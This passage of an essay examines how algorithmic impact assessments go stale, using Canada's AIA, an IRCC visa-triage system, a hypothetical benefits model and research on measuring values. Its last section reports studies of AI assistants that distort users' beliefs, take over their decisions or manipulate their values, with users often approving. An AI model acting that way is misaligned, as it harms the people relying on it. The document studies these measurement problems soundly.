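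The theory also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever the organisation uses it. Real agencies face new laws and recessions as well as feedback, so they would struggle to tell how much of a change their model had caused. *FairSense (2025)* avoids this problem by simulating a lending system. In one simulated run, feedback widens the gap between two groups until the system no longer satisfies demographic parity. The simulation shows how the process could work but not how often it happens.

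*When Predictions Shape Reality (2026)* describes all predictions about people as performative. That seems too broad, because it is hard to see how a prediction could change what a person does if she never hears of it and nobody acts on it.

Feedback can also determine which outcomes an organisation sees, which is known as the problem of selective labels. A lender learns whether the customers it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. If it wrongly refuses reliable borrowers from one group, its records will contain no repayments from them to correct the mistake, and retraining on those records may preserve the mistake indefinitely.

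The invented agency has the reverse problem, because it mainly learns whether an application was correct when it checks that application closely. In the launch figures, 200 of group B's 1,000 applications contain mistakes. The model sends 180 of these to the slower queue, along with 80 correct applications, and misses the other 20. Officials who check the slower queue will find the 80 unnecessary delays, but the 20 applications with missed mistakes will look correct. To measure group B's full error rate, the agency would also have to check a sample from the fast queue. Even then, it might learn nothing about applicants who gave up while waiting.

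### New uses and new standards

A new use can change the harm an error does. If the hypothetical agency started using its rankings for fraud investigations, a wrong ranking that once delayed an applicant by six weeks could now bring her under suspicion. The 10% error rate in the original assessment might still be accurate, but the assessors would have judged the consequences of a different decision.

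The veterans' risk score shows how a model's errors can carry over into a second use. Several offices used the score to identify high-risk veterans and track the share who received a palliative care visit. Between 2018 and 2020, that share stayed between 2.6% and 2.9%. But Kolla and colleagues found that, among the high-risk veterans who received a visit, the share who didn't go on to have the predicted outcome rose from 61.2% to 69.1%. Some of those visits may well have helped, but a manager reading the steady figure wouldn't have known that the mix of patients had changed.

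Standards can change even when the system and its use do not. In 2024, Colorado passed a law that required companies to assess the impact of certain AI systems at deployment, every year, and after major changes. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) notes that the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law that drops the assessment requirement. From January 2027, the new law focuses on giving people notice, explanations of adverse outcomes and human review. An accurate assessment prepared for the old law could have covered little about whether people would understand a company's decisions or could get a human to review them. The repeal also does not reduce the risk that the company's system will wrong someone.

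### Which AIA answers would change

Suppose the invented agency completes the AIA again after six quarters, using the wording the Government of Canada published in 2025. The model is still a sorting tool for the same benefit, so most answers don't change.

| Question | Answer at launch | Answer six quarters later |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 Performance against targets | 10% errors | 10% errors |
| 6.6 Learns as people use it | No | No |
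| 7.2 Type of decision | Social assistance | Social assistance |
| 8.9 Reversibility | Likely reversible | Likely reversible |
| 8.10 Duration of effects | Some last months | Some last months |
| 8.16.1 Performance differs between groups | No | Yes |
| 9.2 Data represent clients | Yes | Depends on the cause |
| 9.3 Biases in training data | No | Depends on the cause |
| 12.18 Regular retraining | Yes | Yes |
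| 12.19 Monitoring of performance | Yes | Yes |

The clearest change is in the answer to question 8.16.1. If the team answers yes, it must say whether the difference in errors between groups is justified, what it has done in response and whether it has considered the later effects on people. But it will answer yes only if it has measured each group's errors again. If it relied on its launch test and the unchanged overall error rate, it could honestly answer no.

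The answers about data depend on why group B's errors increased. The answer to 9.2 might change to no if group B supplied fewer cases for retraining, and the answer to 9.3 might change to yes if officials had recorded group B's outcomes wrongly. After a new law on seasonal earnings, the training data could still include the right mix of people but contain outdated outcomes for them. The agency could then defend its old answer to 9.2, even though the model had become unfair to group B.

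Questions about reversibility and duration concern the effects of a decision, and question 8.21 concerns how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone. The answers can all stay the same when such mistakes become more common, so the total score is a poor measure of whether the system is treating people worse.

The model started with 90 risk points, and the 15% deduction lowered it from Level III to Level II. If it kept its 62 mitigation points, the changed answers would have to add about ten risk points to return it to Level III. Group B's error rate could therefore nearly double without changing the impact level, even if the team answered every question honestly. The written answers under 8.16.1 would record the problem, but anyone who read only the score would miss it.

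### How much reassessment a fixed model needs

The case for frequent reassessment is weak when a fixed model operates in a stable setting. The veterans' risk score showed no significant drift on any of the six performance measures from 2016 to 2018. Repeating a long ethical assessment every few months during that time would probably have revealed little about the model's performance. But nothing in the 2016 to 2018 results predicted the change that followed, when the share of false alarms among high-risk veterans rose from 81.6% for the 2018 scores to 84.3% for the 2019 scores, whose outcomes came in during early 2020. An organisation therefore needs to check regularly whether its setting is still stable, though this check can be much smaller than a new assessment.

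A model can remain usable even when some relationships between its inputs and outcomes change. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* covers intensive-care patients in the Polish region of Silesia between 2010 and 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 associations with death differed significantly between the earlier and later years. A model built on earlier patients still ranked later ones by risk about as well as before, partly because the changes offset one another. However, it predicted too many deaths, an error the researchers call level drift. Adjusting the model's baseline risk can correct this without rebuilding the model. The stable ranking is ethically reassuring if doctors use the model only to compare patients, but less so if they tell a family the predicted chance of death.

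Fixed models can also need close attention, because their performance can still decline. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation and excluded any whose developers had retrained them or changed their decision thresholds. In all four, predicted risks drifted away from actual outcomes after deployment, often before the systems became noticeably worse at telling higher-risk from lower-risk patients. The decline was more closely associated with missing or late data and other changes in working practices than with changes in the patients. We can't tell from four systems at one organisation how common the problem is.

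Property taxes in Cook County, Illinois, are an even clearer case, because the outputs stayed fixed. The county assigns each home a value for tax purposes and keeps it until the next reassessment, usually three years later. Liu compared these values with sale prices. In the southern suburbs in 2017, the county overvalued cheaper homes relative to expensive ones, so their owners paid more than their fair share of tax. Liu measures this with a slope, which is zero when cheap and expensive homes are treated equally and negative when cheap homes are overvalued. The slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38 before the county next reassessed these homes. Prices in the cheaper neighbourhoods had risen faster, which made the old values less excessive and the tax fairer.

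The county then introduced a machine-learning system. In Chicago in 2021, it removed about half of the unfairness between cheaper and more expensive homes. In the southern suburbs in 2023, the same system had no detectable effect on that unfairness. Rising prices had already corrected part of the problem there, and prices then stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, so the new values for those neighbourhoods were too high. Someone who assessed the system only in Chicago would have expected a similar gain in the suburbs. If they had looked only at the suburbs, they might have concluded that the system was no fairer than the old method.

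## Whether Canada's published assessments are kept up to date

Canada's rules call for scheduled reviews, but departments might still generally assess a system only once. Outsiders can count the published AIAs fairly easily, but finding out whether departments have revised them is much harder.

### How many AIAs departments have published

The Government of Canada dates one early AIA, for an online service that handles requests for government records, to October 2018, six months before the directive took effect. By the third review of the directive, in 2022, departments had published only five AIAs under it. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, suggest three reasons: the directive didn't cover older systems, the pandemic drew staff away from other work, and many institutions may not have known about the directive or which systems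 it covered. The last reason is the most worrying, because a department that hasn't heard of the directive could be running a system without the AIA it needs.

The total then grew faster. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, puts it at 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). Late that year, the border agency added an AIA for its Remote Reporting program to the Open Government Portal, and the federal police added one for transcription software. The portal also has AIAs from 2025 for employer inspections, passport facial recognition and study permit extensions. Unless departments had withdrawn some, the total was therefore at least 27 by November 2025.

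That same month, the government released its first register of federal AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 institutions. Departments do not owe an AIA for every entry, so the ratio of about one AIA to fifteen systems does not show how many are missing. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed every entry and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. Many such tools make no administrative decision about anyone, and some entries describe projects at an early stage. Leaving out the internal systems would not give the number owed either. For example, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published an AIA on the Open Government Portal for a pilot of a staffing tool that it would use on people applying for government jobs.

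The register also gives little help in finding outdated assessments. The fields that Das and colleagues list include each system's status, developer, data sources and results, but not its AIA or the date of its last review. They coded the entries for what departments wrote about the algorithm, the organisation's procedures and the judgement of its staff. Departments described technical capabilities and efficiency at length but wrote little about staff training, discretion or how they handle uncertainty. The researchers studied the entries, not the systems in use, so a department that wrote nothing about training may still train its staff well.

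Some systems that do make decisions have no AIA because they were built before the requirement existed. For example, IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the electronic travel authorisation system, which can give some travellers final approval without an officer, and marks an AIA as "not required" for this reason.

On the same list, IRCC exempts several triage tools because they don't "recommend or make an administrative decision". This wording is close to the directive's original, which Bitar and colleagues had already criticised as misleading because the Secretariat also meant to cover systems that only support a decision. The list includes an AIA that IRCC published in 2024, so it must date from after the 2023 amendments. IRCC may be right to exempt a tool that only distributes files among officers. But under the same test, the invented benefits agency could argue that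 its model needs no AIA because it only chooses a queue.

### Looking for revised versions

For each AIA, the Open Government Portal gives the date of release and the date on which the record was last modified. The second date is not a reliable sign that the assessment was revised. The portal shows that two Veterans Affairs AIAs were last modified on 20 and 21 November 2024, police, public health and Treasury Board AIAs on 21 November, and several of IRCC's on 22 November. A spreadsheet of immigration statistics that IRCC first released in 2016 was also last modified on 22 November. Someone probably edited the catalogue in bulk that week, as it is much less likely that so many departments all finished reassessing their systems within three days.

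Other dates are more promising because they stand alone. The portal's record for an AI assistant that helps with the federal pay backlog changed in March 2025, and the one for automated passport processing changed in June. The border agency modified its Remote Reporting record in February 2026, fifteen months after releasing it. These changes could be revised AIAs, corrected descriptions or extra documents, such as the peer reviews and other analyses that departments sometimes post on the same page.

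The published files don't show whether departments update their assessments either. IRCC's first AIA covers a model that helps process applications from spouses and partners in Canada. The Government of Canada offers only one version of it, in English and French, which IRCC published in August 2021. Either the department has never revised it or it has replaced the old file with a new one, in which case readers can't compare the two. In 2025 the Government of Canada drew up a questionnaire that begins with the "published AIA version number". Once departments use it, readers could count the revised versions by opening every file, although a revision might only correct a typing error.

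The number of AIAs that departments have reissued after a real reassessment is therefore unknown. These records also date from spring 2026 or earlier, before the June 2026 deadline for existing systems to meet the amended directive. Departments may have since revised many AIAs to comply.

### The visa-triage system

IRCC's system for sorting visitor-visa applications from outside Canada has the most detailed public record of any system with an AIA. It resembles the hypothetical benefits model because it sorts applications and its reviewers expected IRCC to retrain it every three months.

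The system identifies routine applications and automatically approves them as eligible. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of some people whom the department had approved to visit in the previous ten years. An officer still checks whether the person is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. The system sorts the remaining applications by complexity and sends them to officers for a full review. It can't refuse an application or recommend refusal. IRCC's AIA puts the system at Level II.

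IRCC started with applications from China in April 2018. As Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* explains, the department's Beijing office wrote one set of rules from statistics and past cases, and software then derived a second set from earlier decisions on Chinese applications. The software used a decision tree, which divides applications into smaller and smaller groups by their characteristics. Officers' past decisions therefore helped determine which new applicants got quick approval.

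The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the method in 2018. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Is This Not Enough?* that the reviewers praised it as simple and clear and endorsed retraining every three months. The reviewers also recommended monitoring the settings used in retraining and trying more complex kinds of model. IRCC kept the decision trees because they were easier to explain.

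In January 2022, IRCC published the AIA and extended the system to visitor-visa applications from every country. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister, the department also updated its models for China and India that month and added a third for all other countries. The peer review IRCC published with the AIA was about four years old by then and predated the directive, the updated models and the third model. The Government of Canada acknowledges on the AIA's page that the review doesn't cover everything the directive requires. This is the clearest sign of an outdated assessment in the case, and it was already present when IRCC published the AIA.

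Much less is documented about the years after 2022. If IRCC had followed the three-month cycle, it would have retrained each model about 16 times between January 2022 and the minister's briefing in February 2026. The briefing describes no update after January 2022, but a short political briefing could easily leave out routine retraining. The AIA's record on the Open Government Portal was last modified in January 2025, three years after its release. The record shows only the latest modification date, so there may have been earlier changes too, and it includes no list of versions or description of what changed.

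We can't tell whether revisions of the AIA kept pace with retraining of the models, because the number of each isn't public. If IRCC retrained every quarter, the 2022 AIA described models that it had since replaced many times. If it didn't, the models may still depend on officers' decisions from before 2022, which may not be a good guide to today's applicants. A proper review of the AIA would have to deal with one problem or the other. Das and colleagues list quarterly reviews among the requirements for Level II, which would match quarterly retraining, but the Secretariat lets each department decide how often to review an AIA.

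### What visa applicants describe

The visa study by Das and colleagues also compares the official documents with applicants' own accounts. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada, the oldest from June 2021. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics. Only three topics, containing about 5% of the posts, were specifically about visitor visas, so the researchers read roughly 160 posts closely.

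Many of these applicants were trying to work out what IRCC wanted. One said IRCC had refused a friend a transit visa for lack of money, although the friend had reported having C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Others compared bank balances or asked whether a US visa would speed things up. IRCC reports in the AIA that its algorithm isn't difficult to explain, and the peer reviewers praised its transparency. That may be true for an auditor with access to the decision tree, but it doesn't help applicants, who can't inspect it.

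Applicants also wrote about waiting. One woman found out she was pregnant after her parents had been refused visitor visas. She applied for them again so they could support her, but worried that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. IRCC rates the system's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" and treats refusals as reversible. But visas granted after the birth would come too late for her parents to be there when she most needed them.

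IRCC can reasonably answer that the AIA is about the effects of the triage system, and that refusals and long waits existed before it. Officers make every refusal, and the posts don't show how the system sorted any particular application. The system may even have shortened the average wait. But Das and colleagues point out that most of the time saved goes to people with routine applications, while those with complicated ones may gain little. An average might not show that difference, just as the benefits model's overall error rate didn't show what happened to group B.

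The study can't show that the AIA went out of date, because Das and colleagues didn't compare successive versions of it, or applicants' experiences before and after a retraining. Reddit users also aren't a representative sample of visa applicants, people with bad news may be more likely to post, and the data didn't include deleted posts. The study does suggest that, from the start, the AIA gave too little weight to waiting. If so, completing the same questionnaire every quarter would repeat the omission unless someone also asked applicants how the delays had affected them.

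### The government's account

In *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a question from a member of Parliament, IRCC lists seven published AIAs, all at Level II. The department says that nobody has found it or any employee in breach of the directive. It also reports a perfect score on the questions about the directive in the Management Accountability Framework, which the government uses to assess how well departments are run. This is some evidence of compliance, but the reply doesn't explain what the questions were or whether anyone compared an AIA with the system in use. It gives one publication date for each AIA and doesn't mention any revisions.

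IRCC also writes in *Modernizing Immigration Refugees and Citizenship Canada System for Clients* (2025) that employees continuously review its analytics tools to make sure the results are consistent with those of a full human review. These checks could catch a model that had begun to approve the wrong people. They would be less useful if officers and the model had the same bias, because their results would still agree. In the visa AIA, IRCC also describes bias tests, audit trails and a log of changes, but Das and colleagues found that many of these materials aren't public. IRCC may therefore be reviewing the system carefully out of public view.

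It has become more open about some newer tools. When it launched one for a youth work-permit programme in late 2023, it published a peer review and an analysis of the effects on different groups along with the AIA. Kaye reports that immigration lawyers, who had rarely obtained such analyses when they requested them, learned from this one that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool sorted applicants. They could not have learned this from an impact level alone.

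The Treasury Board's compliance framework provides for responses that range from training to financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority. At the time of the third review, however, the Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under the directive. Bitar and colleagues wrote the review as a draft for consultation, and it represents the views of the Secretariat's policy team, not the government's official position. Among other weaknesses, they acknowledged that the directive didn't specify when a department had to publish its AIA, so publication could come long after launch. They proposed requiring publication before a system went into production.

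The directive originally required the Secretariat to review it every six months. The changes from the first review took more than 18 months to finalise, and by then federal use of AI had changed. The Secretariat's team was nearly always working on a review, which left less time for helping departments apply the rules. The team therefore recommended a review every two years, with extra ones for urgent problems. A department that repeated a full AIA after every retraining could likewise leave its staff less time to fix the problems they found.

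The public record doesn't show that departments assess systems only once, because a department could review an AIA, find that every answer was still right and leave the portal unchanged. But the rule doesn't show that these reviews take place, and a portal date doesn't show what anyone reviewed. Departments could provide much better evidence with little effort by publishing a short dated note after each review, even when they changed nothing. The note would need to identify the version of the model they examined, the evidence they used and any answers they changed.

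## Choosing measures for human-centred values

An agency that reviews an old assessment needs figures or judgements it can compare with the original ones. Accuracy is fairly simple to compare. Each quarter, the invented benefits agency can take a few hundred old applications, have officials decide which queue each one belonged in, and count the model's errors. It has no similar way to measure how much autonomy or dignity its applicants lost.

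### Why error rates are easier to track

Officials who check an application mostly agree on what counts as a mistake, such as a missing payslip, but they may disagree on what counts as a loss of autonomy. One might think an applicant keeps her autonomy as long as nobody deceives or coerces her, while another might think she should also have a say in how the agency handles her claim. They could rate the same case differently without either misreading the file.

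The meaning of autonomy also depends on the setting. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) found several versions of it in conversations with the AI assistant Claude. Autonomy at work concerned a team's performance, in healthcare it had ethical limits, and in education it concerned a learner's development. Its meaning also depends on culture. An applicant whose family makes financial decisions together might want her brother to deal with the agency, and a measure that counted this as a loss of independence would be inaccurate.

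An agency can measure some aspects of respect for diversity by comparing error rates between groups. But those rates could be equal even if the agency's application form had no way to describe a three-generation household and families living in one had to describe themselves inaccurately.

A loss of autonomy, unlike a wrong queue, may leave no trace in the agency's database. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched conversations with Claude for signs that users had acted against their own values, such as regret at having sent a message that Claude wrote for them. They point out that some people never recognise this kind of harm, and that others regret what they did but don't come back to tell Claude. In the benefits case, an applicant who gives up because she can't understand a letter might appear in the records only as a closed claim.

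Users' satisfaction is an unreliable measure of their autonomy. Sharma and colleagues rated conversations for their potential to give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over their decisions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to do so. A company that used approval to measure autonomy could therefore see approval rise while autonomy declined.

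### Validity and reliability

Social scientists have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence and social class. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply the same methods to computer systems. They call the unobservable thing a construct and the step from it to countable data its operationalisation. For example, researchers often use income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, although this understates the status of a wealthy artist with a low income.

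A measure is reliable if it gives about the same result whenever the thing it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Continuous assessment depends on reliability because an agency has to distinguish a change in how it treats people from noise in its measure.

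A measure is valid to the extent that it measures what it is meant to measure and is useful for its purpose. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects and treat each as a matter of degree. The table applies these aspects to one possible measure of autonomy, the share of delayed applicants who appeal.

| Aspect of validity | Question | Applied to the appeal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | No appeals at all from thousands of delayed applicants would look suspicious |
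| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | It leaves out whether applicants understood the system or had an alternative |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same construct? | It should agree with interviews about whether applicants felt able to object |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct? | It may partly reflect who has free time or a lawyer |
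| Predictive | Does it predict related things that it doesn't include? | Offices where appealing is easy should have fewer abandoned claims |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded theories about the construct? | It should rise when the agency makes the appeal form simpler |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the measure? | Managers whose bonuses depend on few appeals may discourage them |

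A measure can be reliable without being valid. Some US healthcare models identify the patients who most need extra care by predicting what their care will cost. Cost is easy to record, but patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. Jacobs and Wallach cite an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, which found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected for extra care were Black. Black and White patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy, and running the model again would have produced the same bias.

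Even a measure that seems factual depends on assumptions. The UK's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived during a one-month period. If an employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, the system could count £2,000 as one month's earnings and cut the next benefit payment. Jacobs and Wallach suggest that the developers might have found this fault with a reliability test that starts the one-month period on different dates and checks whether the claimant's measured income stays the same.

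Jacobs and Wallach ask people who measure a contested construct to state which understanding of it they are measuring, but don't require everyone to agree on a definition first. They argue that many technical disputes over fairness are really about values, and that mathematics makes these disputes harder to follow for the people the system affects. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which describes a benchmark for the values that AI models express, similarly argues that any claim about a measure's validity is also a claim about what matters. For example, an agency that measures autonomy only by counting appeals is in effect treating autonomy as mainly the power to object.

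### Measuring autonomy in the benefits example

Suppose the hypothetical agency now sends applicants a notice about the model, hears appeals against the choice of queue, and lets anyone ask for an official to sort their application instead. The agency divides autonomy into three parts: knowing that a model was used, being able to contest the result, and having a real alternative. This division leaves out other parts of autonomy, such as having a say in the system's design, but it is specific enough to criticise.

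Asking applicants what they understand is a better measure of their knowledge than the share who are sent a notice, which would be close to 100% even if nobody read the notices. Each quarter, the agency phones 200 applicants and asks how the agency decided when to look at their application. At launch, 120 (60%) mention a computer system. If the sample is random, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so a small change from one quarter to the next may be chance.

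Comprehension can also improve without giving applicants more control. If the agency puts "a computer model sorted your application" in bold at the top of the letter, the figure might rise to 80%, even if applicants still don't know what to do about a mistake. The people who don't answer the phone may understand the least. The agency could also ask applicants what they would do if they thought they were in the wrong queue, and look for people who abandoned their claims.

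Appeals are harder to interpret. At the launch error rates, 2,600 applications a quarter go to the slower queue, and 800 of these contain no mistakes. Suppose 52 applicants appeal and officials move 26 of them to the fast queue. The appeal rate is only 2%, but this is weak evidence that applicants are satisfied, because 800 people had good grounds to appeal and at most 52 of them did. The others may not have known they could appeal, or they may have decided against it because an appeal takes eight weeks, longer than the six-week delay.

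The agency then introduces a ten-page appeal form:

| | Before the new form | After the new form |
|---|---|---|
| Applications delayed without good reason | 800 | 800 |
| Appeals | 52 | 20 |
| Appeals as a share of the slower queue | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Successful appeals | 26 | 5 |
| Successful appeals as a share of all appeals | 50% | 25% |
| Successful appeals as a share of unjustified delays | 3.3% | 0.6% |

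Both of the usual figures now look better because fewer people appeal and officials reverse a smaller share of the decisions they review. But applicants have much less power to correct a mistake, as the last row shows. The agency can calculate that row without extra fieldwork because officials discover the 800 unjustified delays when they check the slower queue. On its own, a low reversal rate could mean either that the original decisions were right or that the officials reviewing them rarely disagree with the model.

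The number of applicants who opt out is the proxy for whether they have a real alternative to the model. If 100 of the 10,000 opt out, that 1% rate could mean that people are content with the model, that they missed the option, or that they were put off because officials take ten weeks to sort an application by hand. A change in the rate is no easier to interpret, since more people might opt out because the manual service had improved or because they had stopped trusting the model. The agency would learn more by comparing waiting times and results for the two routes and by having testers try to opt out.

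Question 8.20 of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment asks whether people could suffer because the system is not used on them. Only teams that apply the system to a known share of clients below 100% have to answer it. If the manual route were so slow that nobody chose it, the team could truthfully report 100% and skip the question.

### Separate ratings and combined ratings

The agency shouldn't add its three figures together to get an autonomy score, because an applicant who understands her notice perfectly still can't correct a mistake if she can't complete the appeal form. The same objection applies more strongly to scores that combine several values.

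In question 8.12 of Canada's AIA, the team rates how much the decision could affect individuals' equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. It gives one answer for all four, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and explains it in a text box. The question includes no rule for combining the four, so if a system seriously threatened autonomy but hardly affected the others, one team might answer "very high" and another "moderate".

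*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) describes a European method that rates the risk to each right separately. It advises researchers who seek EU funding for projects that use AI. The European Commission's research department published it, though not as official EU guidance. Assessors rate each risk as low, medium, high or very high and don't turn the result into a number, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*.

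The method appears in more detail in an earlier article about the EU's legal duty to assess fundamental rights, Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. An assessor works through it for one right at a time:

1. Estimate the likelihood of harm from its probability and its exposure, meaning how many people it could reach.
2. Estimate the severity of the harm from its gravity and the effort needed to overcome it.
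3. Combine likelihood and severity into an overall rating for that right.

DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form, follows the same steps and has a table for each of these judgements. Mantelero led the working group that developed the Catalan model, according to APDCAT, Catalonia's data protection authority.

An assessor of the benefits model would consider how often it delays honest applicants and how many of them there are. She would then consider what a six-week delay does to someone without savings, and how easily the agency could repair the harm. Back payments can replace the missing money but may come too late to prevent an eviction.

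Mantelero doesn't let a good rating for one right compensate for a bad one elsewhere. The reason is easy to see if we temporarily replace the words with numbers, from 1 for low to 4 for very high, and compare two imaginary systems:

| | System that closes claims with no appeal | System with several minor faults |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | 2 |
| Dignity | 1 | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 | 2 |
| Equality | 1 | 2 |
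| **Average** | **1.75** | **2** |

The system with the lower average is the only one that does grave harm. Good privacy protection does not compensate someone who has lost her income and can't object. Averaging also treats the step from low to medium as equal to the step from high to very high, although the levels only rank harms. Using the highest rating as the score would identify the grave harm, but a system rated 4 for everything would get the same score, so it is safer to keep all four ratings.

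Mantelero criticises Canada's tool for combining several rights in one variable. This is a particular problem for reassessment. If the risk to autonomy rose from medium to high while the risk to privacy fell from high to medium, a team that reported only the highest risk would answer "high" both times. The team might explain the change in the text box, but someone would have to compare the two explanations.

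Canada has a reason to want a single result, because a list of ratings doesn't by itself determine which precautions a department must take. But the government could set a rule that links ratings to precautions, such as requiring a human to make the final decision whenever any one value receives a very high rating.

Separate ratings also have weaknesses. With only four levels, the rating for equality, like the AIA's impact level, might not change despite the rise in group B's errors. Counting exposure could also lower the rating for a serious harm that affects few people, unless the assessor rated group B separately. So the agency still needs the underlying counts.

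It also matters whether different assessors would give the same ratings. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) reports an indirect test of this with 38 students on a university AI ethics course. Teams of three or four spent part of an 80-minute class completing Canada's AIA or a questionnaire from Microsoft or the US government. Each team assessed an imaginary video chatbot, either for general use or for job interviews. Before and after the exercise, each student chose the most urgent value for the product from a list of seven, and half of them changed their choice.

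The questionnaires seem to have influenced what students noticed. Afterwards, five students listed stereotyping among their main concerns, and all five had used Microsoft's form. Several who had used the US form, the only one with a question about children, worried about children. The study was small and had no group that discussed the product without a questionnaire, so discussion alone may explain some of the changes. Still, the results suggest that revising the AIA's questions could change what departments notice as well as how they score.

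Assessors can't easily settle such differences by consulting an accepted standard. In *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab (2024) found no consensus on what makes an impact assessment good. They cite a review of 38 methods that differed considerably in detail, procedures and subject matter. The EU's rights agency, FRA, interviewed people who build, use or study high-risk AI and reported that many don't know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. An agency assessing a system can at least have two teams rate it independently. If their ratings differ by a whole level, a change of one level between annual reviews is weak evidence of a real change.

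### Measuring values in deployed language models

Researchers have recently tried to measure values in language models on a much larger scale, usually with another language model as the judge. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. They used Claude to remove the mostly factual conversations and to label the values its replies expressed in the remaining 308,210. They found 3,307 different values, most commonly helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations) and professionalism (22.9%). People who checked the labels judged them accurate 98.8% of the time.

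Those labels describe what Claude expressed, which may differ from how it treated people. A reply could praise a user's independence and still pressure her into a decision. Huang and colleagues also warn that Claude might be inclined to find helpfulness in its own replies because it was trained to be helpful. Their method requires real conversations, so a company can't use it before release. Some evidence about a model's values doesn't exist until people use it, which is a reason to keep assessing the model after launch.

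*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) uses invented conversations instead. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future by taking action, and tests six behaviours that might support it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the tests, and the researchers kept 500 for each behaviour. Another OpenAI model, o3, marked the answers of 25 language models, deducting points from a starting score of ten. For example, a model lost seven points if it gave the solution to a student who had asked only for guidance.

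| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

The separate scores show differences that a total would hide. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1%. Scores also changed sharply between versions. On social boundaries, which include declining to become a user's boyfriend or financial adviser, Claude 3.5 models scored about 89% to 94% and Claude 4 models 12% to 24%. An organisation that assessed its chatbot with the older model and then upgraded would have missed this drop unless it tested again. People may disagree about whether the drop is bad, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some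 see nothing wrong with AI companions.

The benchmark's scores were consistent when the researchers reworded or reordered the marking instructions, with agreement of about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But in a study with 468 participants, agreement between each person and the average of the others was 0.32. Agreement between o3 and the average person was 0.58.

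Sturgeon and colleagues take this as support for using o3 as the judge. It gives some support, but a judge may match the average person by ignoring minority views, which is a flaw in a measure of respect for diversity. Disagreement among raters is normal. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which collected 3,060 human ratings of the values in AI responses, notes that people agree only moderately about which values a text expresses.

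*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) questions the use of language models as judges more generally. It distinguishes random errors, which make a measure unreliable, from systematic errors, which make it invalid. Running more tests helps with random errors, because they tend to cancel out, but not with systematic ones. If o3 consistently misunderstands what supports a person's agency, running 3,000 tests will not correct the error.

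The tests in *HumanAgencyBench* are also artificial. Each has only one user message, and all are in English. The value-manipulation tests feature people with odd values, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, to avoid political and religious disputes. A model that respects those values might still put pressure on someone's religious beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to use the scores as targets. Clarifying questions, for instance, can annoy experienced users who want an immediate answer.

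*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al.) looked for harm to users' autonomy in 1.5 million real Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. Signs that this had happened appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound because much of the harm would leave no sign.

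They report that more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a weak test of agreement, because on a four-level scale a judge that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of "none", "mild" and "moderate", and would fail only on the severe cases. The filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

A separate set of conversations, on which users had given feedback, shows how hard it is to interpret a trend. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential to undermine autonomy rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around that time, but Sharma and colleagues don't know whether the models caused the rise. Different people may have started to give feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

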